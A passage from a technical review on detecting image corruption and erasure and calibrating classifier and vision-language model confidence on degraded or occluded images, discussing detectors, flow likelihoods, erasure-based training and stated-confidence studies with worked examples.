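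MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups and uses both levels for detection, had the smallest drop. The best result was 69.66, from the detector SHE after training with AugMix. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, and AugMix mixes several altered versions of each training photograph. After ordinary training, SHE reached 61.21. AugMix helped confidence much less, adding only 2.35 points.

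Another approach, outlier exposure, adds images of unfamiliar objects, from classes outside the known ones, to the training set. It trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made such examples with an image generator. Their method, SONA, changes the object in a training photograph but keeps much of the background, so the network has to rely on the object. They used ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes.

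| Known classes | Method | AUROC with clean images | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 60.79 |
| | SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 |
| | MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 83.34 | 54.35 |
| | Outlier exposure | 84.84 | 56.58 |
| | SONA | 88.38 | 58.22 |

SONA still scored higher than confidence in the full-spectrum test, but both lost about 30 points. Learning to recognise changed objects did little to stop false alarms on known objects in unfamiliar conditions. With new classes that differ more from the known ones, such as textures and plants, SONA's AUROC fell from 95.87 to 70.69.

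*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes but could greatly reduce accuracy under covariate shift, in tests that included CIFAR-10-C. A network that learns to be uncertain about images unlike its training data may also become uncertain about damaged images of known classes. In Yoon and colleagues' full-spectrum test, however, outlier exposure left accuracy almost unchanged (44.29%, compared with 43.92% for ordinary training).

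Methods that only adjust the features of a trained network have not solved the problem either. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its method performed about as well as similar methods on the full-spectrum tests, where the older ASH did best. On CIFAR-10-C, these adjustments left classification accuracy about the same on average.

### When everything in view has the same damage

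Fog or a dirty lens affects new objects as well as familiar ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested this case by applying the same 15 corruptions, at the highest severity, to both groups. This also removes the shortcut of treating corruption as a sign of a known class. The table shows AUROCs for ImageNet, averaged over five collections of new images:

| Detector | Clean | Both groups corrupted |
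|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.94 | 72.81 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.87 | 37.77 |
| ViM | 87.60 | 30.28 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.57 | 26.25 |
| DART | 96.13 | 89.05 |

ViM was slightly better than confidence on clean images, but under corruption it usually rated images of new objects as more familiar than images of known ones. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between the incoming images and the stored information about the training features.

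Their own method, DART, doesn't use stored training features. It compares the images in the current stream with one another:

1. In the first batch, use confidence to split the images into probably known and probably new, and average the features of each group to get two reference points.
2. For each later image, measure its distances $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ to the two points and compute the score $d_{\text{new}} / (d_{\text{known}} + d_{\text{new}})$. An image at distance 2 from the known point and 6 from the new one scores 0.75.
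3. Split the batch again by this score, discard extreme cases and move each reference point part of the way towards its group's new average.

DART averages scores from several layers because, in one example, noise made the groups harder to separate in late layers and blur did so in early ones. It also regularly checks whether the two reference points have swapped places and corrects them if they have.

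DART's average AUROC was 89.05, but its results varied widely by type of new image. It scored 99.43 on close-up textures and about 93 on scenes and on plants and animals. On ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of unfamiliar objects, it scored only 66.63, and the best competing method scored 65.83. DART may therefore be much better at recognising a different kind of picture than at recognising a new object in an ordinary photograph. On small photographs from CIFAR-100, its AUROC under corruption was 77.69, while another method that adapts to the stream reached 83.56.

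DART also needs the stream to contain both groups. In the main tests, half of the images in each batch were new. Lee and colleagues report reliable results with only 1% new images, if the reference points are good from the start. Mixing all five collections of new images lowered the AUROC to 68.08, because one reference point could no longer represent them all.

DART can still detect unfamiliar objects when only some of the images are damaged. It reached 93.93 on a stream of clean and noisy photographs. But it always splits a batch into two groups. If a batch contained no new objects and some of its photographs had a grey square, DART might well separate the intact images from the erased ones, and it would then flag the erased ones as new objects.

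### Feature density and missing cameras

Losing a camera on a self-driving car is similar to erasing a large region of an image. In *OCCUQ*, Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) studied a network that combines images from six cameras into a three-dimensional map. The map divides the surroundings into half-metre cells and assigns each a class, such as a type of object or empty space.

Their detector fits one Gaussian distribution per class to the features of cells from the training data. For a new cell with features $h$, the density is

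$$q(h) = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the weight of class $c$. A low density means that the network has rarely seen similar features, and the detector treats this as epistemic uncertainty. The method also limits how strongly the final layers can magnify small differences, so that distances between features bear some relation to distances between inputs.

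Heidrich and colleagues compared clean scenes with scenes affected by five kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and missing cameras. The average AUROCs were:

| Score | All-scene corruptions | Front camera only |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, one network | 54.12 | 50.01 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble of five | 69.58 | 55.26 |
| Feature density | 80.17 | 57.81 |

Feature density detected corruption better than an ensemble and took 0.45 seconds per scene, compared with 2.11 for the ensemble. But when the damage affected only the front camera, even feature density did little better than chance. A detector that works well when the whole scene is damaged may therefore miss damage to a single region.

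Heidrich and colleagues also used density to improve calibration. They raised or lowered the temperature according to each scene's density instead of keeping it fixed. On corrupted scenes, this reduced the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.017, although they had tuned the adjustment only on clean scenes.

The same density score also indicated high uncertainty around rare road signs at a construction site, so a driver given only that score could not tell a rare sign from a faulty camera.

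### Does a generative model find an erased image unlikely?

Generative models seem to offer a more direct test, because a damaged photograph ought to be improbable. Viviers and colleagues studied normalizing flows, which use reversible steps to turn an image $x$ into a vector $z$ with a simple, usually Gaussian, distribution. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \right| .$$

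The last term accounts for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the image. Flows tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate more than what a picture shows.

This is why a flat patch can make an image more likely. Imagine a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and measure the cost of a pixel as minus the base-2 logarithm of its predicted probability, in bits. A lower total cost means a higher likelihood. Suppose an ordinary textured pixel costs 4 bits and a pixel in a flat grey area costs 1 bit, because it matches its neighbours. A grey square with sides of $s$ pixels saves 3 bits for each pixel inside it. Let its sharp edges add 5 bits for each of about $4s$ pixels. The total cost then changes by

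$$20s - 3s^2 \text{ bits}.$$

| Side of the square | Change in cost (bits) | Effect on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | +33 | Lower |
| 7 pixels | −7 | Slightly higher |
| 10 pixels | −100 | Higher |

In this example, a small grey square makes the photograph less likely, but a larger one makes it more likely, even though it removes more information. A square of random noise makes the photograph less likely. If each pixel takes one of 256 brightness values with equal probability, any model needs at least 8 bits per pixel on average to encode the noise, so a noisy square with sides of 10 pixels takes at least 400 more bits to encode than the original texture.

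Viviers and colleagues found the same contrast with whole-image damage. Likelihood was very sensitive to noise, but blurred and colour-shifted images received high likelihoods. They measured how well several scores separate ImageNet200-C, a set of corrupted photographs, from the clean originals. Glow is an established flow. CovariateFlow, their own flow, models an image's fine detail given a blurred version of the image.

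| Score | Glow | CovariateFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 36.2 | 25.5 |
| Typicality | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Both combined | 64.5 | 72.3 |

Judged by likelihood alone, corrupted photographs usually looked more probable than clean ones. On CIFAR-10-C, which has a larger share of noise, the same scores were slightly better than chance, at 57.7 and 58.3.

Typicality is a way to catch images that are too likely. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all sequences contain some tails. In the same way, an image can have a higher likelihood than any normal photograph and still be abnormal. Viviers and colleagues estimate typicality from $G(x)$, the size of the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. Their combined score measures how far both quantities are from their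 usual values in either direction:

$$\text{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{G(x) - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}\right| .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations on the training images. The gradient score detected blur and colour shifts well but missed noise, so each part makes up for the other's failures. A high combined score indicates shift, but not whether the object is new.

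A small erased region could still go undetected. At 4 bits per pixel, a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels takes 16,384 bits to encode. Another photograph with slightly less texture, at 3.9 bits per pixel, takes about 410 fewer. The 100 bits saved by the grey square would be too small a difference to distinguish from this ordinary variation.

No one seems to have directly measured likelihood on partly erased photographs, so these effects of squares remain predictions. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out generative detectors because they had not been shown to work at the scale of ImageNet and generally performed worse than other detectors.

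A correction for image complexity might help. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Erasing*, describe a 2020 method by Serrà and colleagues that subtracts a complexity estimate $C(x)$ from the cost under the model:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - C(x) .$$

The size of a compressed image file can serve as $C(x)$. Busy photographs need more bits under the model and also make larger files, so much of the ordinary variation cancels in $S$. If a grey square lowers the number of bits the model needs by 100 but the file size by 300 bits, $S$ rises by 200 bits and the image looks more suspicious. If both fall by the same amount, $S$ does not change.

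### Erasing a patch to test an image

Xing and colleagues use erasure as a probe. They remove the central 16 by 16 pixels of an intact image of 32 by 32 pixels and ask a network to predict them from the surroundings $x_r$. The score is the average cost of the true pixels $x_{f,i}$ under the prediction:

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{N_f} \sum_{i=1}^{N_f} \log_2 P(x_{f,i} \mid x_r),$$

where $N_f$ is the number of erased pixels. A network that receives the whole image can simply copy it, so the cost is near zero for every kind of picture. Removing the centre forces the network to predict something it hasn't seen, and how difficult this is varies between collections. The network trains once, on small ImageNet pictures, and then works with other collections without retraining.

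A single score is a weak signal, so the method compares the distribution of scores in a group of images with the distribution for known images. With CIFAR-10 as the known collection and house numbers from street photographs as the new one, the AUROC was 99.7 for groups of five. With faces as the known collection and CIFAR-10 as the new one, it was 91.2 for groups of five and 99.4 for groups of ten. These collections look very different, and all the images were undamaged before the probe, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method can tell a corrupted image of a familiar object from an image of an unfamiliar one.

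The probe could also give a misleading result if the central patch was already damaged. If the network predicts a Gaussian distribution with the right mean and standard deviation for each hidden pixel, the negative log-likelihood of a real pixel is on average 0.72 bits higher than that of a pixel exactly at the mean. A patch filled with the predicted mean colours would therefore look more normal than the real content, by about 185 bits over its 256 pixels. A fill far from the predicted colours, such as black in a bright scene, would look less normal.

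## Can training on erased images make the uncertainty correct?

A detector can flag an erased image, but the classifier still has to give probabilities for it. Training the classifier on erased images with their original labels can make those probabilities correct without modeling what the hidden pixels might have contained. How well this works depends on the amount of training data and on how closely the erasures in training match those in later images.

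### Why ordinary labels are enough

Classifiers usually train by minimising log loss, which is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the training examples. Suppose each training step erases a random part of an image, chosen without looking at the image, and keeps the original label as a single class with probability 1 (a one-hot label). Many originals can leave the same visible pixels $v$, and their labels occur with frequencies $p(y \mid v)$. If the network outputs the probabilities $f$ for those pixels, its average loss is

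$$-\sum_y p(y \mid v) \log_2 f_y \;=\; H\big[p(y \mid v)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid v)\,\|\,f\big) .$$

The network can't change the entropy term, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when $f$ equals $p(y \mid v)$, the ideal average over completions.

Among the 1s and 7s whose top strip is grey, half are labelled 1 and half are labelled 7. A network that answers 50/50 on these images has an average loss of 1 bit, while one that gives 7 a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.74 bits. Training therefore pushes the network towards 50/50, even though each label names one digit with certainty.

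*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proves this for vision transformers trained with random masks. It also covers networks that learn from an existing classifier's outputs instead of labels. At the optimum, such a network outputs the average of that classifier's predictions over the possible completions, so it inherits any overconfidence the classifier has. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) extends the result for labels to other strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score.

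### Overconfidence on nearly empty images

The proof concerns the average loss over all images that could occur, but a network trains on a finite set. Suppose the mask leaves only a 3×3-pixel window of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The window holds 27 colour values, so few other training images are likely to contain exactly the same one. A network that has memorised which window belongs to which photograph can output the right label with certainty and bring its training loss close to zero. A network that gives the correct uncertainty would have a loss of about 3 bits on the same window, so minimising the training loss favours memorisation.

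On new photographs, the order reverses. If the memoriser assigns 99% probability to its chosen class and is right 15% of the time, its average loss is about 8.3 bits, whereas assigning 10% to each of the ten classes would give a loss of only 3.3 bits.

Drawing a new mask at every step makes memorising harder, because the window can sit in 900 positions on each of 50,000 photographs. Memorising is still possible, since the colours in a window may identify the photograph. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022) note in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* that modern networks can memorise even large datasets.

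Completely blank images are safer because they all look the same. The best a network can do on them, even on its training set, is to output the class frequencies. A network could therefore look perfect in a test on blank images and still be badly overconfident on images that are 95% erased.

The obvious precaution is to monitor the loss on erased images held out from training. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) does this for networks that predict from arbitrary subsets of their inputs. It decides when to stop training using a validation loss averaged over five masking rates, from nothing hidden to everything hidden.

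### Random Erasing

The best-known version of this training began as a way to raise accuracy. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, used these steps for each training image:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image alone.
2. Otherwise, draw an area between 2% and 40% of the image and a ratio of height to width between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. Place a rectangle of that size and shape at a random position inside the image.
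4. Give every pixel in the rectangle a random value, and keep the label.

Training with a rectangle of random values pasted over images lowered an 18-layer residual network's error on intact CIFAR-10 photographs from 5.17% to 4.31%. Filling the rectangle with an average colour did about as well (4.35%), while black (4.62%) and white (4.85%) helped less. When random values covered half of each test image, the network trained with erasing classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 25% for the network trained without erasing.

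Half the image is slightly more than the 40% maximum erased in training, but the shapes and fill were the same, so this was an easy test of transfer. Zhong and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the network's confidence matched its accuracy.

A more recent comparison, *AGVBench* (2026), tested training methods on images of veins, which some security systems use to identify people. Networks trained on images with patches cut out or swapped stayed stable as random squares grew to cover half the image, while those trained with other methods deteriorated quickly. This occlusion test also measured recognition, not calibration.

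### Lowering the target as more is hidden

Liu and colleagues change the label as well as the image. They shift each training photograph partly out of the frame and lower the target probability of its class according to the share $v$ that remains visible:

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})(1 - v)^k ,$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the chance level and $k$ sets the shape of the curve. The other classes share the remaining probability equally. They chose $k = 2$, which roughly matches how human recognition declines as more of an object disappears. With 100 classes, the targets are:

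| Share visible | Target for the labelled class |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.01 |

The recommended version also gives heavily cropped images less weight in the loss. Combined with another augmentation method, it cut the calibration error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 0.049 to 0.018, while the error rate fell from 18.6% to 14.2%. An ensemble of five networks from earlier work had a calibration error of 0.033. In a separate test on ImageNet, squares covered 80% of each photograph. A standard network classified 3.4% of these images correctly, and one trained with softened labels and a different augmentation method classified 19.0% correctly.

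The calibration figures come from ordinary test images, and the occlusion test measured only accuracy, so together they don't show whether the network's confidence was well calibrated on the occluded photographs.

The log-loss argument also implies that softened targets are wrong in principle. If one-hot labels already lead to the ideal probabilities, softening them counts the missing information twice. Suppose 20% of a photograph is visible and shows a tiger's stripes, making the ideal probability of "tiger" 90%. With softened targets, the best output for "tiger" is only $0.9 \times 0.37$ plus a very small amount, or about 33%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that stripes can identify a heavily hidden tiger, while a barely visible cloak could be almost any garment.

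Softening does limit the overconfidence caused by memorising. A network that recognises the training photograph from a fragment now learns to output 37% confidence instead of 100%. If it is right 15% of the time on new fragments, it is still overconfident, but far less so. Reducing only the weight of cropped images does not change the probabilities that minimise their loss, because all examples with the same mask get the same weight.

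### Choosing a placeholder

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, work out what the fill must be for the argument to hold. Their method replaces randomly chosen inputs with fixed placeholder values during training, and uses the same placeholders for inputs that are missing later. They prove that the best predictor then gives the ideal probabilities for whatever inputs remain, under two conditions:

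- The placeholder lies outside the range of real values, so the network can always tell that an input is missing.
- The mask is independent of both the inputs and the label, so the fact that something is missing carries no news about the class.

They suggest −1 as the placeholder for a number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an extra category for a categorical input. In a simulation with two numerical inputs, they removed one and measured the divergence between the network's probabilities and the true ones. It was 0.0003 or 0.0007, depending on which input was missing. When the placeholder was the mean, which real inputs can also take, the divergence was 0.018 or 0.021. With only the first input available, the error rate was 25.6% with the recommended placeholder and 35.5% with the mean. A model fitted to that input alone had an error rate of 25.3%, so having to handle several masks added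 only 0.3 percentage points with the recommended placeholder.

The advice is harder to apply to images, because Nguyen and colleagues found that filling a whole image with −1 can make training unstable. They recommend using zeros or the mean image instead. On brain scans with some scan types missing, the mean image worked best and −1 worst. They justify these in-range values on the grounds that a complete image of zeros is extremely unlikely, even if single zeros are common.

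That reasoning works for a missing scan, but small black blocks are common in pictures of handwritten digits, so a partly erased 7 can still look like an intact 1. Giving the network the mask as a second input avoids this problem, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* does this for its tabular data.

Some training data already have gaps, and these may not be random. For instance, a clinic may skip a test because the patient seems healthy. Nguyen and colleagues mark such gaps with a separate placeholder, such as −10 instead of the 10 used for random knockouts. The network can then learn that the original gaps are informative and the random ones aren't.

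### One network for thousands of masks

An image divided into 16 patches has 65,536 possible sets of visible patches, and a single network has to give good probabilities for all of them. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, study the drawbacks of relying on one network in this way. In dynamic feature selection, a program acquires inputs one at a time and chooses each based on what it has seen so far, as a doctor orders tests. After every step, the classifier has to predict from an incomplete input.

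They define the cost for a set $S$ of visible inputs as

$$\Delta_S = R_S(f_{\text{shared}}) - R_S(f_S),$$

where $R_S$ is the expected loss with only $S$ visible, $f_{\text{shared}}$ is the network trained on many sets, and $f_S$ is one trained on $S$ alone. An unlimited network with unlimited data would have no gap. A real one has to compromise, and it tends to do worse on sets that training rarely included. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues count this gap as epistemic uncertainty, because a better model could remove it.

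They also tested whether the probabilities were right, using five tables of mostly medical data. For each set of inputs, they trained a separate reference classifier and measured how far the probabilities from six methods diverged from it. The most accurate method (66.6%) had a divergence of 0.88, while the least accurate (56.8%) had the smallest divergence, 0.15. The other four methods showed no clear pattern. The reference classifiers are also rough, because some of the tables have only a few hundred rows. Still, the result suggests that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a method for incomplete inputs.

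On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, calibration error fell steadily as the program revealed more patches. Memorising would produce this pattern, but a poor compromise between masks could too. With two patches visible, two of the methods had very similar entropy but clearly different calibration errors, so a user could not have told from the entropy alone which was better calibrated.

### When the masks change

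A network learns only about the masks used in its training. In *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers*, Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues (2020) measured the resulting error exactly by using an artificial medical model with 24 yes-or-no variables, small enough to compute every true probability. They trained one network on masks that revealed only variables closely tied to a single disease. It did well on masks of that kind, but when the test revealed variables at random, its error grew with the number revealed, because many of those combinations had never occurred in training.

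A masking rule can make every mask equally likely and still leave large gaps in training. If each of a digit's 784 pixels is erased with probability 0.5, nearly all masks hide between 45% and 55% of the image, so the network almost never trains on a nearly complete digit. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and then applies it to each input, so training covers all amounts of erasure. On pixels, this rule would still produce scattered holes and almost never a solid block.

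Nguyen and colleagues found that training on the wrong pattern of missing data can make a classifier worse. Their networks identified trees from a street photograph and an aerial one. When they removed the aerial view at one of their two sites, a network trained with whole views missing had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.35. A network trained with scattered features missing scored 0.24, below the 0.30 of a network trained on complete data.

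The problem disappears if the user controls the masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes a system that masks parts of each image to block any stickers an attacker may have placed on a sign. Its classifier trains on images covered by pairs of these masks, so the masks come from the same fixed set in training and in use.

Independence can also fail, because damage may depend on what the picture shows. Suppose a camera photographs frogs and toads equally often, and rain leaves visible smears on 30% of the frog pictures but only 10% of the toad pictures. If a smear hides everything that distinguishes the two animals, the correct probability of a frog is 75%, because the smear is evidence of a frog. A network trained with random masks predicts 50%. Training on real smeared photographs would bring the prediction to 75%, but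 that figure would be overconfident if someone moved the camera to a place where smears are unrelated to the species.

A learned selector can break independence during training. If the selector sees the whole input before choosing what to reveal, its choice can leak information about the hidden part, and a predictor trained with it may not learn the ideal probabilities. *Explaining by Removing* raises this objection to INVASE, which trains a selector and a predictor together.

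### A brown stain on the lens

For example, a wildlife camera might use a network to tell foxes from badgers. The network was trained on photographs with random grey squares covering up to 10% of the image, and its confidence on such photographs is correct. Then mud dries on the lens and leaves a brown stain over 40% of every picture. In 400 photographs, 200 of foxes and 200 of badgers, the stain hides all of the animal except its legs, which could belong to either species.

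The stain doesn't depend on which animal is behind it, so the correct prediction for these photographs is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. But the network has learned to ignore grey areas, not brown ones. If large brown areas were nine times as common in its fox photographs as in its badger photographs, it treats the stain as fur and predicts "fox" with 90% confidence and an entropy of 0.47 bits. That prediction is right for 200 of the 400 photographs.

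Repainting the stain grey would remove the false fur, but the grey area would be four times larger than any in training, so the network still might not answer 50/50. The camera needs both the repainting and a network trained with larger grey areas, because that training doesn't help while the stain stays brown.

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, combine the two repairs. They covered photographs of 196 kinds of car with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke and rubble. For a network trained on clean cars, vegetation and rubble did more harm than plain grey of the same extent. Their method works as follows:

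1. Compare each part of the photograph with clean reference photographs and score how unusual it looks.
2. Paint the unusual regions grey.
3. Estimate the hidden share from the average score.
4. Choose, from a set of networks trained with different maximum amounts of grey, the one that best fits that share.

The last step matters because each network did best when the hidden share was near the maximum it had trained on. Averaged over all amounts of occlusion, the full method was 18.5 points more accurate than a network trained directly on cars behind vegetation.

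The method works worst when most of the image is hidden, which is when it is needed most. With 20% of the image hidden by rubble, the scores separated hidden from visible pixels with an AUROC of 94. With 80% hidden, this fell to 58, not far above chance. Gijzen and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration, so the method might still be overconfident about cars that are barely visible.

### Is calibration any better on unseen patterns?

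Recent studies that report calibration mostly remove whole inputs, such as a sound recording or one of several scans. Chlon, Chlon and Awada (2025), in *AECF*, paired handwritten digits with spoken ones, then tested networks without the sound. A network always trained with both inputs got 55.4% of the digits right, with a calibration error of 0.240. A network trained with inputs removed at random got 98.1% right, with an error of 0.009. Training with missing inputs can therefore improve both accuracy and calibration, at least on an easy task where the remaining input is enough.

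Their own method goes further and penalises the network whenever it is more confident with fewer inputs. This is right on average, but it discourages the justified rise in confidence when one of two conflicting cues disappears.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, reviewed methods for handling missing inputs and found none that checked whether confidence stays calibrated. Moayedikia proposed randomly removing inputs during training and setting a separate conformal threshold for each combination of available inputs. This method kept its target coverage for each combination on three real datasets. Those datasets have only two or three inputs, so at most seven combinations need a threshold, but regions of a photograph can be erased in far too many combinations to calibrate each one separately.

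All these tests use combinations that also occurred in training or calibration, so they don't answer the question about the brown stain. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) states that the user needs fresh calibration data if the reason for the missing data changes. In the closest test of erased photographs, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues measured calibration with few visible patches and found it was poor. Accuracy results support the hope that training on erasures will transfer to new shapes, sizes and fills, but calibration results offer hardly any support.

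### Losing the alarm

Successful training on erased images can make it harder to detect a dirty lens. Suppose the camera's operator gets an alarm when the average entropy exceeds 0.8 bits. Before training on erasures, mud on the lens raises the average from 0.3 to 1.2 bits and sets off the alarm. After training on realistic mud, the network identifies most animals from what remains visible, and the average rises only to 0.4 bits. The classifier works better, but the alarm stays off, so the operator doesn't know to clean the lens.

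The ideal probabilities would behave the same way, so this isn't a flaw in the training. A separate image-quality check can give a warning instead. A stain stays in the same place while animals and weather change, so a program could look for pixels that hardly vary over a day. This would also distinguish the stain from a rare animal, which may not be possible from a single photograph. The average score that Gijzen and colleagues use to choose a network could also provide a warning, though an unfamiliar animal might trigger it too.

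## Do vision-language models express doubt when the image is degraded or hidden?

A model that answers in words could report a dirty lens itself, by replying that a stain hides most of the animal. Vision-language models (VLMs) of this kind take an image and a question and write an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. They don't choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers read their uncertainty in other ways:

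- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is.
- Token probability comes from the model's output distribution. A common version averages the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in the answer, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ is the image and question.
- Agreement requires asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten answers are "fox", agreement is 70%.

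Stated confidence, token probability and agreement between repeated runs can all mislead. A model may write "90%" because that is a common thing to write. Token probability also depends on wording: a model that is equally likely to write "sofa" and "couch" gives each a probability of 0.5, even if the picture clearly shows one. Agreement avoids this problem if someone groups the synonyms, but it needs many runs. Those runs also share one set of weights, so unlike an ensemble, they can't show whether other plausible models would disagree.

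### Noise, blur and darkness

Companies often don't release their models' token probabilities, so tests of proprietary models tend to use stated confidence. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and 2024. They added noise, blur and JPEG compression at five strengths to the images for 36 everyday questions, 29 deliberately hard ones and 13 counting tasks.

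On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage grew, while stated confidence hardly changed. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model and every kind of damage. The gap widened more clearly on the hard questions. In one example, GPT-4V spotted a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With mild noise added to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

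The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted refusals as neither right nor wrong, which can make a model look better calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on each of 36 images and it gets 18 right, a gap of 40 points between confidence and accuracy. If it refuses to answer for 12 of the images it would have got wrong, it is right on 18 of 24, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. GPT-4V refused blurred everyday images more often than the other two models and also had the lowest calibration error on them. Refusing is a useful way to express doubt, but it is little evidence of how reliable the stated confidence is on the remaining images.

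With open models, researchers can compare stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, made this comparison for Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which have only about two billion weights each. For each of 100 food photographs, the models had to choose the dish's name from four options. Ferdous tested them on the clean photographs and on versions degraded by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and lower resolution, each at three severities. This gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

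SmolVLM rarely produced a usable confidence at all. Qwen2-VL did, but its average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each signal ranked Qwen2-VL's right answers above its wrong ones:

| Condition | Wrong answers (about 100 images) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
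| Lowest resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The result for clean images depends on a single wrong answer, so it is much less certain than the paper's interval of 0.86 to 0.97 suggests. Resampling the same 100 images can't show how other errors would rank. Token probability does better in all of the next four rows, which is better evidence because each row has 7 to 13 errors.

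Token probability lost this advantage in severe low light, where Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 0.42, and its token probability was close to chance at separating wrong answers from correct ones.

Temperature scaling made calibration on the dark images worse, as it can with ordinary classifiers. On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. The same temperature increased the calibration error on the dark images from 0.650 to 0.756. These results come from two very small models and one kind of photograph, and the models had no option to decline to answer.

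### What stated confidence responds to

One possible reason the confidence is nearly constant is that the model attends little to its own description of the image. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. The model describes the image, reasons about it, answers, and then gives a confidence from 0 to 10.

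When the team replaced the description with a different one, the smaller model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. Hiding up to three quarters of the written reasoning lowered confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. After phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and did not tend to fall.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to tie confidence to the image by training a model to state one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower value, so 0.2 for the image and 0.9 for the reasoning combine to 0.33. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this training cut the smaller model's average calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116. But after training, replacing the description left confidence almost unchanged in 82% to 90%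 of cases, about twice as often as before.

That may not be a fault, because the model still had the original image and question and could estimate how hard the question was without relying on its description. These tests changed only the text, so they don't show how confidence responds to a damaged image.

Stated confidence was also unreliable in some newer proprietary models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked four models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it gave a confidence of 5, but only 29% when it gave 7. The other three models also tended to be less accurate when they were more confident. The test did not involve degraded images.

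### Answering without the picture

Most VLMs combine an image encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, with a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. The language model generates an answer from those tokens and the question. Training rewards a correct answer whether it came from the picture or from the wording of the question. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, cite earlier findings that some parts of these models attend up to five times more strongly to text than to the image. A model can therefore write a fluent answer to "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture.

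A model is right to rely on language when the image is missing, because the ideal prediction is again an average over everything the hidden image might show. If 80% of the bananas people ask about are yellow, the model should answer "yellow" with 80% confidence. It should not report 99% confidence or describe brown spots as if it had seen them.

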